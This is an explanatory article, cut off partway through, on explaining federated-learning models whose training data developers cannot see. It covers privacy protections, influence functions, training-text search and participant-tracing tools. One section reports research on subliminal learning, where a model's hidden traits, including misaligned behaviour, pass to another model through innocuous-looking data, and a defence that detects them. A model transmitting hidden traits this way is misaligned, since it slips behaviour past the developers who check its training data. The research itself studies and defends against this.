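# Explaining models trained on data their developers cannot see: interpretability in federated learning

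## What can a federated developer see, and what stays hidden?

Federated learning trains one shared machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate holders. Each participant, such as a phone or a hospital, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the result to a central server, which combines the results into one global model. Google researchers introduced and named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016), which proposed learning from the text and photos on people's phones without collecting either. Google has since used it for word prediction in Gboard, its Android keyboard, and Apple has used it for Siri's speech recognition. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) also lists hospitals that jointly train models on medical records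 and banks that jointly train fraud detectors.

Interpretability is the effort to explain why a model produces a given output. Suppose a keyboard model suggests "tomorrow" after "see you". One explanation could be based on the training data, in which many users typed "see you tomorrow". Another could be based on the input, if "see" contributed more to the suggestion than the rest of the message. A third could describe the model's inner workings, including which internal units became active and how they raised the score of "tomorrow".

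A federated developer usually has the finished model and can study its inner workings much as any other developer would. Explaining an output by its input is harder, because many methods compare that input with a sample of ordinary inputs, which the developer may not have. The developer also cannot see the training data. Augenstein, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2019) explain in *Generative Models for Effective ML on Private, Decentralized Datasets* that the raw examples stay on the devices and the person building the model gets only parameters and statistics. A Virginia Tech thesis, *Interpretability and Debugging for Distributed Privacy Preserving Machine Learning* (2026), still describes debugging and interpretability in this setting as an open problem.

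### Why not pool the data?

Data holders are often unwilling or not allowed to hand over their data. Everything a person types on a phone, including passwords, passes through its keyboard. Hospitals and companies have confidentiality and legal obligations. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), a long survey of the field, adds the case of a single company that cannot combine its data from different regions.

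Private data are also often better than the public substitute. People write differently in chats than on Wikipedia, as McMahan and colleagues pointed out, and the photos on a phone differ from those on Flickr. Private data can also come already labeled, because the next word a user types is what the keyboard model should have predicted. A developer who cannot read the real data could study a closely matching public dataset to interpret the model, but if one existed, there would have been much less reason to build the federation.

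### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. Avent and colleagues describe a typical one in five steps:

1. The server selects some participants. A phone usually qualifies only while it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. The selected participants download the current global model and a training program.
3. Each participant trains the model on its own data for a while. The changed weights (the numbers inside the model that training adjusts) are its update.
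4. The server collects and combines the updates, and may drop stragglers once enough participants have reported.
5. The server changes the global model accordingly and starts the next round.

On phones, a round typically involves 50 to 5,000 devices, and training a model takes 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days.

The standard way to combine the updates is federated averaging, which gives participants with more data more say:

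$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^{k}_{t+1}$$

Here $w^{k}_{t+1}$ is the value that participant $k$ returns for a weight, $n_k$ is the number of training examples it holds, and $n$ is the total number of examples across the participants. Take three hospitals with 100, 100 and 200 examples, which return the values 2, 4 and 10 for one weight. The new value is

$$\frac{100}{400}\cdot 2+\frac{100}{400}\cdot 4+\frac{200}{400}\cdot 10 = 0.5+1+5 = 6.5$$

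The server repeats this for every weight in the model. The averaging already loses information. If the hospitals had returned 10, 10 and 3, the average would also have been 6.5, but the large hospital would have been at the low end instead of the high end. Someone who sees only the average can't tell which case occurred.

Averaging the weights of separately trained networks doesn't always produce a good model. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition models on 600 images each. When the two started from different random weights, their average was a bad model. When they started from the same weights, the average had a lower error on the full training set than either model alone. This is why every participant in a round starts from the same copy of the global model.

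### Uneven data

Participants' data are rarely alike. One person's messages do not represent a country's, and a children's hospital treats different patients from a cancer centre. Researchers call such data "non-IID" (not independent and identically distributed) or, more plainly, uneven. The amounts differ too, because some people type far more than others.

Uneven data make updates hard to interpret. If the large hospital returns 10 while the others return 2 and 4, it may have unusual patients, a faulty scanner or a clerk who mislabelled half the images. With a pooled dataset, the developer would open the files to find out which.

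Participation is also uneven. Daly and colleagues report that when Google trained a Japanese keyboard model on its older federated system, 35.5 million phones were available at some point over 38 days, but only 8.5 million of them contributed. Phones were more likely to be selected if they were available more often, or when few others were. The model was therefore trained on a skewed sample of the users' data, and nobody could read the data to check the skew.

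### Many phones or a few organisations

Federations come in two main kinds, and the difference matters a good deal for explanation. A federation of phones ("cross-device" in the literature) can draw on up to ten billion devices. Most are offline at any moment, and 5% or more of those in a round typically drop out before it ends. According to the survey, the server has no identifiers for them, and a given phone will probably take part only once in a training task. A federation of organisations ("cross-silo") usually has between 2 and 100 members. They are nearly always available and can join every round, and the server can address each by name.

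In a federation of twelve hospitals, it therefore makes sense to ask which participant caused an error, because someone can contact that hospital. With millions of anonymous phones, the same question may have no usable answer even in principle, and a developer would do better to ask what kind of data caused the error.

### Secure aggregation

An update can reveal a user's data even though it doesn't contain the raw data. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) gives a simple example. In many language models, each word in the vocabulary has at least one weight that changes only if the user typed that word, so anyone who reads the update can list the words the user typed.

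The server, however, needs only the sum of the updates. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that lets the server compute this sum without seeing any individual update. In its simplest form, each pair of participants agrees on a random number, called a mask, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. The masks make each message look random, but they cancel when the server adds all the messages.

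Each of the three hospitals multiplies its value by its number of examples, which gives 200 for hospital A, 400 for B and 2,000 for C. The arithmetic wraps round at 10,000, as a clock does at 12.

- A and B agree on the mask 3,100, which A adds and B subtracts.
- A and C agree on 5,200, which A adds and C subtracts.
- B and C agree on 900, which B adds and C subtracts.

A then sends 8,500, B sends 8,200 and C sends 5,900. Each number on its own gives no information about the hospital that sent it. Their sum is 22,600, which wraps round to 2,600, and dividing that by the 400 examples gives 6.5 as before.

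Phones can drop out, which leaves their partners' masks uncancelled. Bonawitz and colleagues had each participant split its secrets into pieces and distribute them among the others, so that if enough participants remained, they could rebuild the missing masks. They also gave each participant an additional private mask, because otherwise a server could falsely declare a phone absent, collect the pieces and unmask its update. The protocol tolerates the loss of up to a third of the participants. For about a thousand users with a million values each, it requires 1.73 times as much communication as sending the values openly.

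Even with this protection, the server can still learn that someone in the group typed a particular word, though not who. The protection also weakens as the group gets smaller. In a federation of two hospitals, either one can subtract its own contribution from the sum and recover the other's.

### Differential privacy

Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the developer but does not limit what their sum reveals. If only one person in a million types a certain name, the name may still leave a trace in the sum, and models can memorise unusual training examples. Differential privacy addresses this by mathematically limiting how much one person's data can change a released result.

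Federated systems usually mask each participant's contribution in two steps. They first clip the updates, shrinking any that exceed a fixed size to that size, so no participant can move the model by more than a known amount. Then they add random noise large enough to mask a contribution of that amount. For one English Gboard model in 2026, the noise on each weight was roughly five times the largest change that a single phone could make. Each round combined updates from 6,500 phones, so a pattern common to many of them could add up to more than the noise, while one phone's contribution stayed hidden.

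The formal definition compares two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ only in one participant's data. A training procedure $A$ satisfies $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differential privacy if, for every set $S$ of possible results,

$$P(A(D)\in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(A(D')\in S)+\delta$$

The number $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. If we ignore it, $\varepsilon = 0$ would mean that no one's data make any difference, and $\varepsilon = 1$ means that including a person can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely. A smaller $\varepsilon$ is stricter. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) reports more than thirty Gboard language models with $\varepsilon$ between 0.994 and 13.69. At 13.69, the factor of 2.7 becomes about 880,000. These are worst-case bounds, and real leakage may be far smaller, but a bound that loose guarantees little privacy.

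Differential privacy makes it hard for a developer to explain an output by pointing to one person's data, because it is designed to keep any one person's influence from showing up in the model. Patterns common to many people can remain.

Where the noise is added also matters. If the server adds it, the result is more accurate, but everyone has to trust the server to do so honestly. If each phone adds enough noise to protect itself before sending anything, that trust is unnecessary, but accuracy suffers badly. As a compromise, each phone can add a little noise, and secure aggregation then sums what the phones send. Google tried this for a model that helps users select text, but the noise was too small for a meaningful formal guarantee.

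### Three levels of visibility

What a developer can explain depends on which of these protections are in force. Three levels cover most cases:

| Level of visibility | What reaches the developer | In the hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Individual updates | Each participant's update, separately | 2, 4 and 10, and which hospital sent each |
| Sums only | One combined update per round | 6.5 |
| Noised results only | Combined updates, statistics or a finished model, after clipping and noise | 6.5 shifted by clipping and random noise |

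Plain federated averaging lets the developer see each participant's update. Methods that trace an output to a participant generally rely on these updates, because they need to compare one participant's model with another's. Secure aggregation prevents this comparison by showing the developer only the sum of the updates. If noise had to hide a whole hospital's contribution in a federation of only three, it would swamp the average and make the results nearly useless. A small federation would more plausibly use noise to protect single patients, which might leave a hospital's overall influence visible.

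Google's practice has shifted toward the arrangements lower in the table. Daly and colleagues reported in 2024 that systems from 2017 to 2020 relied on the server to combine updates promptly and offered no formal anonymity. From 2021, cryptographic and trusted aggregation could hide individual updates, and differential privacy covered some released models.

In the newest system, Gboard phones encrypt their training examples and upload them to trusted execution environments, hardware-isolated parts of a computer whose contents the operator cannot read. These environments release only noised results, so the developer still sees nothing else. One training run used 17.8 million uploads. For an English model, the new system cut the measured privacy loss to a third of the production model's with no loss in typing performance. However, the raw data leave the phone, in encrypted form, which the original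 idea of federated learning ruled out. The 2019 survey had advised against sending raw examples to such hardware because a security failure would expose more than it would if phones sent only updates.

The term "developer" can cover people with different levels of access. A server administrator may have access to exact sums, while the engineers who design the model receive only noised ones. An analysis that runs on the server before noise is added can therefore use more information than the engineers are allowed to see, provided its output is safe to release.

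### Hidden data and distributed computing

Some training runs resemble federated learning but use data the developers can see. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model with 10 billion weights, trained on computers from 30 independent providers across three continents. Each machine, or cluster of machines, trained on its own for about 38 minutes, and then the system averaged the changes, which closely resembles federated averaging. But the text came from five public collections, with 55% of the main mix from FineWeb-Edu, a set of educational web pages. The developers released the training data along with the model, so anyone can search it for a phrase the model produces.

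The same holds for a much larger run. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, let anyone with suitable hardware join the training of a 72-billion-weight model, mostly on public web text that the contributors downloaded in portions. To catch cheats, a validator tested whether a contributor's update improved the model more on the text assigned to that contributor than on other text. The validator needs the text to run this test, and in a hospital federation that would mean having the patients' records. Google's new system for phones, by contrast, had so far trained models of at most 10 million weights.

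*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reverses this arrangement, with public training data and a model that no contributor can see in full. The system trained Pluralis-8B, which has 8.6 billion weights, on FineWeb-Edu using 330 contributors' machines. Each contributor held only one section of the model, and the paper reports that no single party ever had all the weights. Anyone can search the training data to help explain the model, but a researcher who wanted to study its inner workings would first have to obtain the separate sections.

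## Why do developers explain a model by its training data?

The code that builds a neural network can be free of bugs and the network can still misbehave, because so much of its behaviour comes from the data. A developer who wants to know why a model makes a mistake therefore often begins by reading some of the examples it learned from. Augenstein and colleagues list six tasks for which developers usually do this:

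1. Sanity checks. Before training, a developer opens a few random examples. A glance is enough to notice that a program has split sentences in the wrong places.
2. Misclassified examples. If a model misses fractures in X-rays, the missed images may turn out to have the wrong labels.
3. Unknown labels. A keyboard model has a fixed vocabulary and marks every other word as unknown. Reading the unknown words shows which new slang, or which names in the news, it lacks.
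4. Weak subgroups. Developers track accuracy by country, time of day or user. If a speech model does badly in one country, recordings from there may reveal an accent that is rare in the rest of the data.
5. Human labelling. Nobody has written down what is in a user's photo, so a person has to look at it and add the label.
6. Bias detection. A developer might train a smile detector on donated photos and install it on the phones of people who look different from the donors. It may then judge smiles partly by gender. Comparing the two sets of photos shows who is missing.

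All six tasks require someone to look at examples that the developer in a federation is not allowed to see. Augenstein and colleagues proposed generating synthetic examples to look at instead.

Their list fits what other developers say about their work. In *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (2019), Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues reviewed 1,059 bug reports, code changes and forum posts, interviewed 20 researchers and practitioners, and sorted the faults they found into 92 types. They then surveyed 21 other developers, of whom 95% had encountered faults in training data, the highest figure among the survey's 15 categories, and 86% had encountered faults in data preparation. Of those who had encountered training-data faults, 78% said that finding and fixing them took a lot of effort.

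The survey was small, but interviewees brought up a shortage of training data 14 times and wrong labels 12 times. The online material contained only one case of wrong labels and no shortages. Humbatova and colleagues' explanation is that a forum post rarely solves this kind of problem. Many data faults also produce no error message. One interviewee had loaded images with their colour channels in the wrong position, and the program ran anyway. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) still uses the taxonomy to classify real faults.

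### Which examples produced this output?

Reading training examples can reveal problems in the data, but it doesn't show which examples led to a particular output. Training data attribution tries to estimate this. The most direct method is to delete one example, train the model again and see how the output changes. Testing a million examples this way takes a million training runs. An influence function uses the finished model to estimate the effect of each deletion without retraining. The idea comes from 1970s statistics, and Koh and Liang's *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) brought it to neural networks.

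A tiny model is enough to derive it. The data are 1, 2 and 9, and the model is a single number $\theta$ that should lie as close as possible to all three. For an example $z$, the loss (the measure of error) is

$$L(z,\theta)=\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-z)^2$$

The value with the lowest average loss is the mean, which is 4. If we delete the 9 and train again, the model becomes the mean of 1 and 2, which is 1.5. The influence function tries to predict this without retraining, as follows:

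1. At the trained value $\theta^*$ the average loss is at its lowest, so its slope is zero. Each example still has a slope of its own, called its gradient and written $\nabla L(z,\theta^*)$. Here the gradients are 3, 2 and −5, and they cancel.
2. Now give one example a little extra weight $\varepsilon$. The gradients no longer cancel. The slope at $\theta^*$ becomes $\varepsilon\,\nabla L(z,\theta^*)$, so the best value of $\theta$ has to move.
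3. The distance depends on the curvature $H$, which is how fast the slope of the average loss changes as $\theta$ moves. For a small move $\Delta$, the slope changes by about $H\Delta$. Setting the new slope to zero gives $H\Delta+\varepsilon\,\nabla L(z,\theta^*)=0$, and therefore $\Delta=-\varepsilon H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^*)$.
4. Each of the $n$ examples has a weight of $1/n$ in the average, so deleting one means setting $\varepsilon=-1/n$. The predicted change is

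$$\Delta\approx\frac{1}{n}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta^*)$$

For the 9, the gradient is −5, the curvature is 1 and $n$ is 3. The predicted change is −5/3, so the estimate is about 2.33, while the true answer is 1.5.

The estimate is too small because it extends a straight line from the current model. Deleting the 9 also removes a third of the curvature, which the formula doesn't include. The relative error shrinks with more data. For a mean of $n$ examples, the estimated change is always $(n-1)/n$ of the true one, which is two-thirds for three examples and 99.9% for a thousand. The estimates also rank the examples correctly in this model, since all three are too small by the same factor.

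One more step connects the example to an output. Let $z'$ be the query, meaning the case that the developer wants to explain. Multiplying the query's own gradient into the formula, and dropping the constant $1/n$, gives the usual influence score:

$$I(z,z')=\nabla L(z',\theta^*)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta^*)$$

Suppose the query is 6. Its gradient is −2, so the scores are 10 for the 9, −4 for the 2 and −6 for the 1. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) interprets a positive score to mean that the model would be less confident in its prediction without that example. Here the 9 keeps the model closer to 6, while the 1 moves it further away. Deleting the 1 would move the model from 4 to 5.5.

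The calculation therefore needs the finished model, the query, the gradient of each candidate example, and the curvature of the loss over all the data. A federated developer has the model and can choose a query, but the gradients and the curvature depend on data that the participants hold. Whether the participants can compute the scores jointly is a separate problem.

Even with all the data, nobody can compute $H$ exactly for a large model. It is a table with a row and a column for every weight, so a model with a billion weights needs a billion billion entries. Researchers use approximations instead, some of which ignore curvature altogether. The derivation also assumes that training has reached a true minimum and that the loss curves upward in every direction. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, point out that neural networks usually violate both conditions,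 and that the standard fixes change what the score measures. The effect of a deletion, which the score is meant to estimate, can also change when the same network is retrained with different random choices.

### Influence scores in language models

Sindlinger and colleagues ran one of the most careful tests of influence scores so far. They chose a property, such as a grammatical pattern or a fact, then trained one model on the full text and another on the text without the sentences that contained that property. If only the first model got a test sentence right, it had presumably learned the property from the removed sentences, so a good influence score should rank those sentences near the top. The models were versions of GPT-2, an older and fairly small design, trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

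On average, the removed sentences scored higher than the rest, but the top-ten lists were much less consistent. For sentences such as "there are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked examples contained the pattern. For reflexives such as "the boy hurt himself", at most 30% did, while a keyword search found the right sentences every time. For facts, the best figures were 35% on one body of text and 26% on Wikipedia. These rankings also compared each test sentence with a wrong version of it, which a developer may not have in practice.

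Many of the apparent misses were relevant in a looser sense. "The boy hurt his knee" may well help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". For facts, 66% of the top ten examples in the Wikipedia model mentioned only one of the two names, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both. Other highly ranked examples look more like accidents of the method. "Buenos Aires, October 23.", for example, scored well partly because the scoring favours very short texts.

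There may also be no single example that explains what a model learned. The Wikipedia model had learned about 660 of the 3,221 facts for which its training text offered reasonable support. After Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences that named both halves of each learned fact, and many that named only one, the retrained model failed on 261 of these facts but still got the other 400 or so right. The filter probably missed some supporting sentences, and some answers in a multiple-choice test are easy to guess. But a model can also learn a fact from many indirect hints, in which case a list of ten sentences will not explain it.

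Results are similar for larger models. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ruis and colleagues of models with 7 and 35 billion weights. In that study, documents supporting a fact reached the top 500 in only 30–55% of cases. Chang and colleagues found in 2025 that keyword search was better than an influence method at finding texts that state a fact. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues suggested that the scores respond largely to surface wording.

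A high score also doesn't guarantee that changing the example will change the model. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes recent findings that influence estimates can correspond only weakly to what happens when developers remove or reweight the data. To be sure, developers have to retrain the model. Dai, Zhou and colleagues did this for 15 grammatical patterns in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026). Removing the indirect evidence that influence functions had picked out hurt accuracy more than removing the same number of random sentences. The scores were therefore informative, but checking them took about 5,700 GPU-hours, or nearly eight months on a single graphics processor.

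Different methods can also give different answers, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) still describe finding the data that most influenced an output as a fundamental open problem. Their method trains the model slightly towards a text it has produced, and slightly away from it, and measures how its loss on the training examples changes, so it also requires access to those examples.

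### Searching the training text

Searching the training data for the model's words takes less computation. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that does this for the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, whose training data are public. For the largest of these models, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

The tool's search takes only about four and a half seconds because the developers sorted the text in advance. Their index lists every position in the training data in alphabetical order of the text that starts there, so finding a phrase is like finding a word in a dictionary. Given a response, the tool finds the longest stretches that occur word for word in the data and keeps the long and unusual ones, about 23 for an average response of 458 tokens. It then fetches up to ten documents for each stretch and ranks them by how well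 they match the whole conversation.

When a model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, for instance, the tool showed training documents with the same words, which a reader could check. The tool has also helped with debugging. According to HKUST Library's *Look Inside an LLM with OLMoTrace*, the institute found that a model with 13 billion weights was giving the wrong knowledge cutoff date, traced the claim to data from a late stage of training, and used this finding to improve the next model. This is similar to the work with misclassified examples on Augenstein and colleagues' list.

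Liu and colleagues warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes of the output. The documents are often only loosely related to the conversation. The top-ranked document averaged 1.82 on a relevance scale from 0 to 3, as judged by another language model.

Exact search also misses copies with small changes. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) notes that a curly quotation mark or a moved line break can hide a copy, so the number of matches is only a minimum. In code, renaming the variables can also hide a copy. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with such changes and found that it did well on snippets of 7 tokens but fell far behind a rival method on those longer than 15.

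A developer who has the whole training text can also count how often each word follows a given phrase. In the example of the keyboard that suggests "tomorrow" after "see you", if "see you" occurs 1,000 times in the training text and "tomorrow" comes next in 300 of them, a model that simply matched the text would give "tomorrow" a probability of 30%. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) compared such counts with the predictions of models that have between 70 million and 12 billion weights. In a sample chosen to include common and rare phrases of different lengths, the two agreed to within about half a percentage point for 20% of the phrases. For those phrases, the counts almost fully explain what the model predicts. The other 80% ranged from close agreement to no agreement. Some of the differences came from chance in training, and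 others from the design of the network.

### What a federation takes away

| Analysis | What it needs | What a federation removes |
|---|---|---|
| Sanity checks, misclassified examples, unknown labels, weak subgroups | Examples that a developer can select and read | The examples |
| Human labelling | Unlabelled examples that people may look at | The examples |
| Bias detection | The training data and the data the model meets in use | Whichever of the two is private |
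| Deleting and retraining | Control over each example, and many training runs | Control over single examples; each new run needs the participants again |
| Influence functions | The model, a query, every candidate's gradient and the curvature over all data | The gradients and the curvature |
| Corpus search | An index of the complete training text | The text |
| Next-word counts | Exact counts over the complete text | The text and the exact counts |

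For this kind of explanation, losing access to the data does more harm than losing access to the model. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, studied outsiders who have the training data but can't open the model. Outsiders who knew the general type of network could train a substitute on the same data and get useful attribution scores from it. Even untrained networks gave scores better than chance. Zhang and colleagues left out the case federated developers face, in which the data are missing, reasoning that attribution means scoring individual training examples and there is little to score without them.

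### Data that look harmless

Even with full access to the training data, a developer can't always explain a model's output. Influence scores can rank the wrong examples highest, and text search can find a sentence that had little to do with the output. A method for federated models should be compared with this rather modest record.

Reading the training data can also completely fail to explain a model's behaviour. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another through data that have no visible connection with the trait. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) recounts the best-known case. Researchers instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to owls and trained a "student" model on the rest. The student then named the owl as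 its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Misaligned behaviour, which goes against what the developers intended, passed through number sequences in the same way.

Gisler and colleagues found the effect in ordinary sentences too. Their teachers paraphrased text supplied by the researchers, and a separate model removed any paraphrase that changed the meaning. A student trained on a dolphin-loving teacher's paraphrases of sentences unrelated to animals chose dolphins 19 points more often than a student of a neutral teacher. When the sentences were insults about dolphins, the difference was still 18 points, though someone reading that dataset would expect the opposite result. The effect varied a lot between animals, and for owls it was not statistically significant.

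Researchers disagree about how much subliminal learning matters outside the laboratory. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the original result in one model, Qwen2.5-7B, but found a weaker effect in a second and almost none in a third. In one case, a Qwen student model whose teacher had been told to love Donald Trump named Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with about 0.06% for a student of a neutral teacher. Yet a simple classifier trained to separate a panda-loving teacher's numbers from ordinary ones scored 0.53, where 0.50 is chance.

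Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, go further in their doubts. LoRA is a way of adapting a model that takes little compute, because it trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. In their experiments, the effect depended on the size of the add-on and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions at the start of a conversation. One student chose wolves in 50% of its answers when these instructions matched the ones from training, but in only 13% when there were no instructions. Before any training, the rate was 9%. However, *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed traits through chains of models, each trained on the previous one's output, and found that traits that reached the first student faded only slowly.

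The evidence suggests only that, in some common training set-ups, neither careful reading nor a simple statistical test will find the cause of a trait in the data. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording where the data came from and testing the model that produced it. A federated developer may be unable to do either, because they can't inspect the text on a phone or a company's server, which could come from a person or another model.

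A model's weights may reveal a trait that its training examples do not. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, used a single teacher with a hidden preference to produce datasets for seven tasks. They trained a fresh copy of the same student on each dataset and compared the resulting changes in the weights. Skills should change the weights by different amounts from task to task, while the preference should change them in nearly the same way every time. For example, if a skill contributes 10, 1 and 7 in three of the tasks and the preference contributes 2, 2.1 and 1.9, the skill has the larger average, 6 against 2. But dividing each average by the variance of its contributions (a measure of spread) gives about 0.4 for the skill and 300 for the preference.

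Egan and colleagues apply the same idea to all the weights at once. This gives them a direction of change that they can exaggerate until the model starts bringing up its favourite animal in unrelated conversations, which lets them recover the preferences without knowing in advance what to look for. Their seven sets of weight changes resemble the updates that a server receives in plain federated averaging. However, all seven datasets came from one teacher, while data from seven hospitals is unlikely to share a single source. The method also needs each set of changes separately, which secure aggregation would prevent.

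## Which participant is responsible for a given output?

A developer who cannot read the training examples can sometimes still find out whose examples shaped an output. Suppose ten hospitals train a model to recognise tissue in microscope images, and it mistakes tumour tissue for fat. In plain federated averaging, each hospital sends the server its own trained copy of the model, and a copy trained on mislabelled images should differ from the rest. Waris Gill's thesis, *Interpretability and Debugging for Distributed Privacy Preserving Machine Learning*, brings together FedDebug, TraceFL and ProToken, three tools that rely on such differences. They run on the server, use only what participants already send, and need no change to the participants' software.

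### FedDebug: finding the odd model out

*FedDebug* (Gill, Anwar and Gulzar, 2023) deals with a developer who notices the global model getting worse and suspects one participant. The obvious check would be to test each participant's model on labelled images, but the server has none. FedDebug uses random images instead. They look like static and have no correct label, but they still activate some of a model's neurons (its internal units). Since all the models have the same design and began the round with the same weights, the tool can compare them neuron by neuron:

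1. It runs every participant's model on a supply of random images.
2. It keeps an image if at least five models agree on a label for it, and if the same group of models has not already agreed on an earlier image. By default it stops at ten images.
3. For each image, it records which neurons in each model exceed a small threshold.
4. It leaves out one participant at a time and counts the neurons that all the remaining models activate. The suspect is the participant whose absence gives the highest count.

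Say hospital A's model activates neurons 1, 2, 3 and 5, B's activates 1, 2 and 3, C's activates 1, 2, 3 and 6, and D's activates 3, 5 and 7. If D is left out, the other models have neurons 1, 2 and 3 in common. If A, B or C is left out instead, the remaining models have only neuron 3 in common. FedDebug would therefore pick out D.

To test FedDebug, Gill and colleagues gave one participant entirely wrong labels, such as "cat" for "bird". The tool found this participant in every test, across 36 settings with 10 to 50 participants. When two to seven participants were faulty, it found 90.3% of them on average, but only 50–80% with 50 participants and the ResNet-50 network design. In a test with two faulty participants, accuracy fell to 75% when the total number of participants reached 400.

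Milder faults were also harder to find. When 40% of a participant's labels were wrong, accuracy in finding that participant was 58% for one network design and 87.5% for another. But such faults do less damage. Even when one participant in ten had 70% of its labels wrong, the global model's accuracy fell by only about 5%.

A bigger problem is that a model can be unusual for good reasons. A children's hospital in a federation of general hospitals would probably produce an unusual model even if all its labels were correct. When Gill and colleagues tested uneven data, they varied the amount each participant had, but not the kind. FedDebug also compares whole models, so it gives a developer the same suspected participant for every misread scan.

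### TraceFL: dividing a neuron's value

The same three researchers turned to single predictions in *TraceFL* (Gill, Anwar and Gulzar, 2025). Their method uses the fact that federated averaging only multiplies and adds. A neuron does the same: it multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds the results. If $w_k$ stands for participant $k$'s weights in one neuron, $p_k$ for its fraction of all the training examples, and $z$ for the neuron's inputs, then

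$$w\cdot z=\Big(\sum_k p_k\,w_k\Big)\cdot z=\sum_k p_k\,(w_k\cdot z)$$

The neuron's value therefore divides exactly into one share per participant. Take two participants with equal amounts of data, one with the weights (2, 0) and the other with (0, 4). The averaged weights are (1, 2). For the input (3, 1), the global model's neuron has the value

$$1\cdot 3+2\cdot 1=5$$

The first participant's share is half of $2\cdot 3+0\cdot 1$, which is 3. The second participant's share is half of $0\cdot 3+4\cdot 1$, which is 2.

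A large share of an unimportant neuron should count for little, so TraceFL multiplies each share by the neuron's gradient. Here the gradient is the rate at which the score of the predicted label rises as the neuron's output rises. If it is 0.2, the two participants get 0.6 and 0.4. TraceFL repeats this for the active neurons throughout the network and adds up the results:

$$T_k=\sum_j \beta_j\,c_j\,p_k\,(w_{k,j}\cdot z_j)$$

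In this formula $c_j$ is the gradient of neuron $j$, and $\beta_j$ gives more weight to later layers, which respond to features closer to the final answer. A last step, called softmax, turns the totals into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$\tilde T_k=\frac{e^{T_k}}{\sum_i e^{T_i}}$$

With totals of 0.6 and 0.4, the final scores are about 0.55 and 0.45.

The inputs $z_j$ always come from the global model. If the tool ran each participant's model separately, the early layers would pass different inputs to the later ones, and the shares would no longer add up. But with global inputs, a late neuron's inputs already reflect every participant's influence on the earlier layers, so a participant that mainly shaped those layers may get too little credit. Summing shares over many layers also gives only a rough measure of influence, because the totals do not add up to the final prediction.

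Gill and colleagues tested TraceFL on six datasets: colon tissue, abdominal scans, two standard image collections and two text collections. They used four network designs, including an early GPT model with 117 million weights. The experiments had between 100 and 1,000 participants, usually with ten taking part in each round. For correct predictions, they report that TraceFL identified the responsible participant with an average accuracy of 99%.

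That figure is not very impressive, because Gill and colleagues counted a success whenever the top-ranked participant had training examples with the predicted label. If six of the ten participants in a round had such examples, a random choice would succeed 60% of the time. A participant with no examples of mucus, for instance, will also tend to train its model away from that answer, so a much simpler comparison of the models' final layers might do nearly as well. They also did not check whether the prediction would have changed without the top-ranked participant.

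Their test on wrong predictions was stricter. They switched one label at one of ten participants, for example by marking cancer-associated tissue as fat, and looked for the source of the resulting errors. TraceFL identified the source in 99.3% of cases on average across images and text. On the image tasks, it was right 100% of the time and FedDebug 32%. FedDebug did especially badly where the participants held different kinds of data. It found the source 44.4% of the time in the least uneven version of the abdominal-scan test and never in the most uneven version. Gill and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is lopsided, because FedDebug looks for a faulty model and not for the source of a single prediction. TraceFL is slower, at 3.7 seconds against 1.1, but this hardly matters when a training round takes minutes or hours.

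### ProToken: tracing generated text

TraceFL works on models that choose one label from a fixed list, but a language model's answer can contain hundreds of tokens, each depending on the ones before it. *ProToken* (Gill, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to such answers by scoring every token separately and adding up the scores.

Tracing every neuron would take too long. ProToken estimates that a 100-token answer from a model with a billion weights and five participants would require 500 billion computations. It therefore examines only the last few of the blocks that make up the model. Early blocks mostly handle grammar and basic meaning, while later ones carry more of what the model has learned about the task.

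Within each of these blocks, the tool uses two layers. One merges the results of attention, the mechanism that brings in information from earlier tokens. The other is the last layer of the ordinary network that follows. For every token, ProToken then does the following:

1. It lets the global model generate the token and saves the inputs to the chosen layers.
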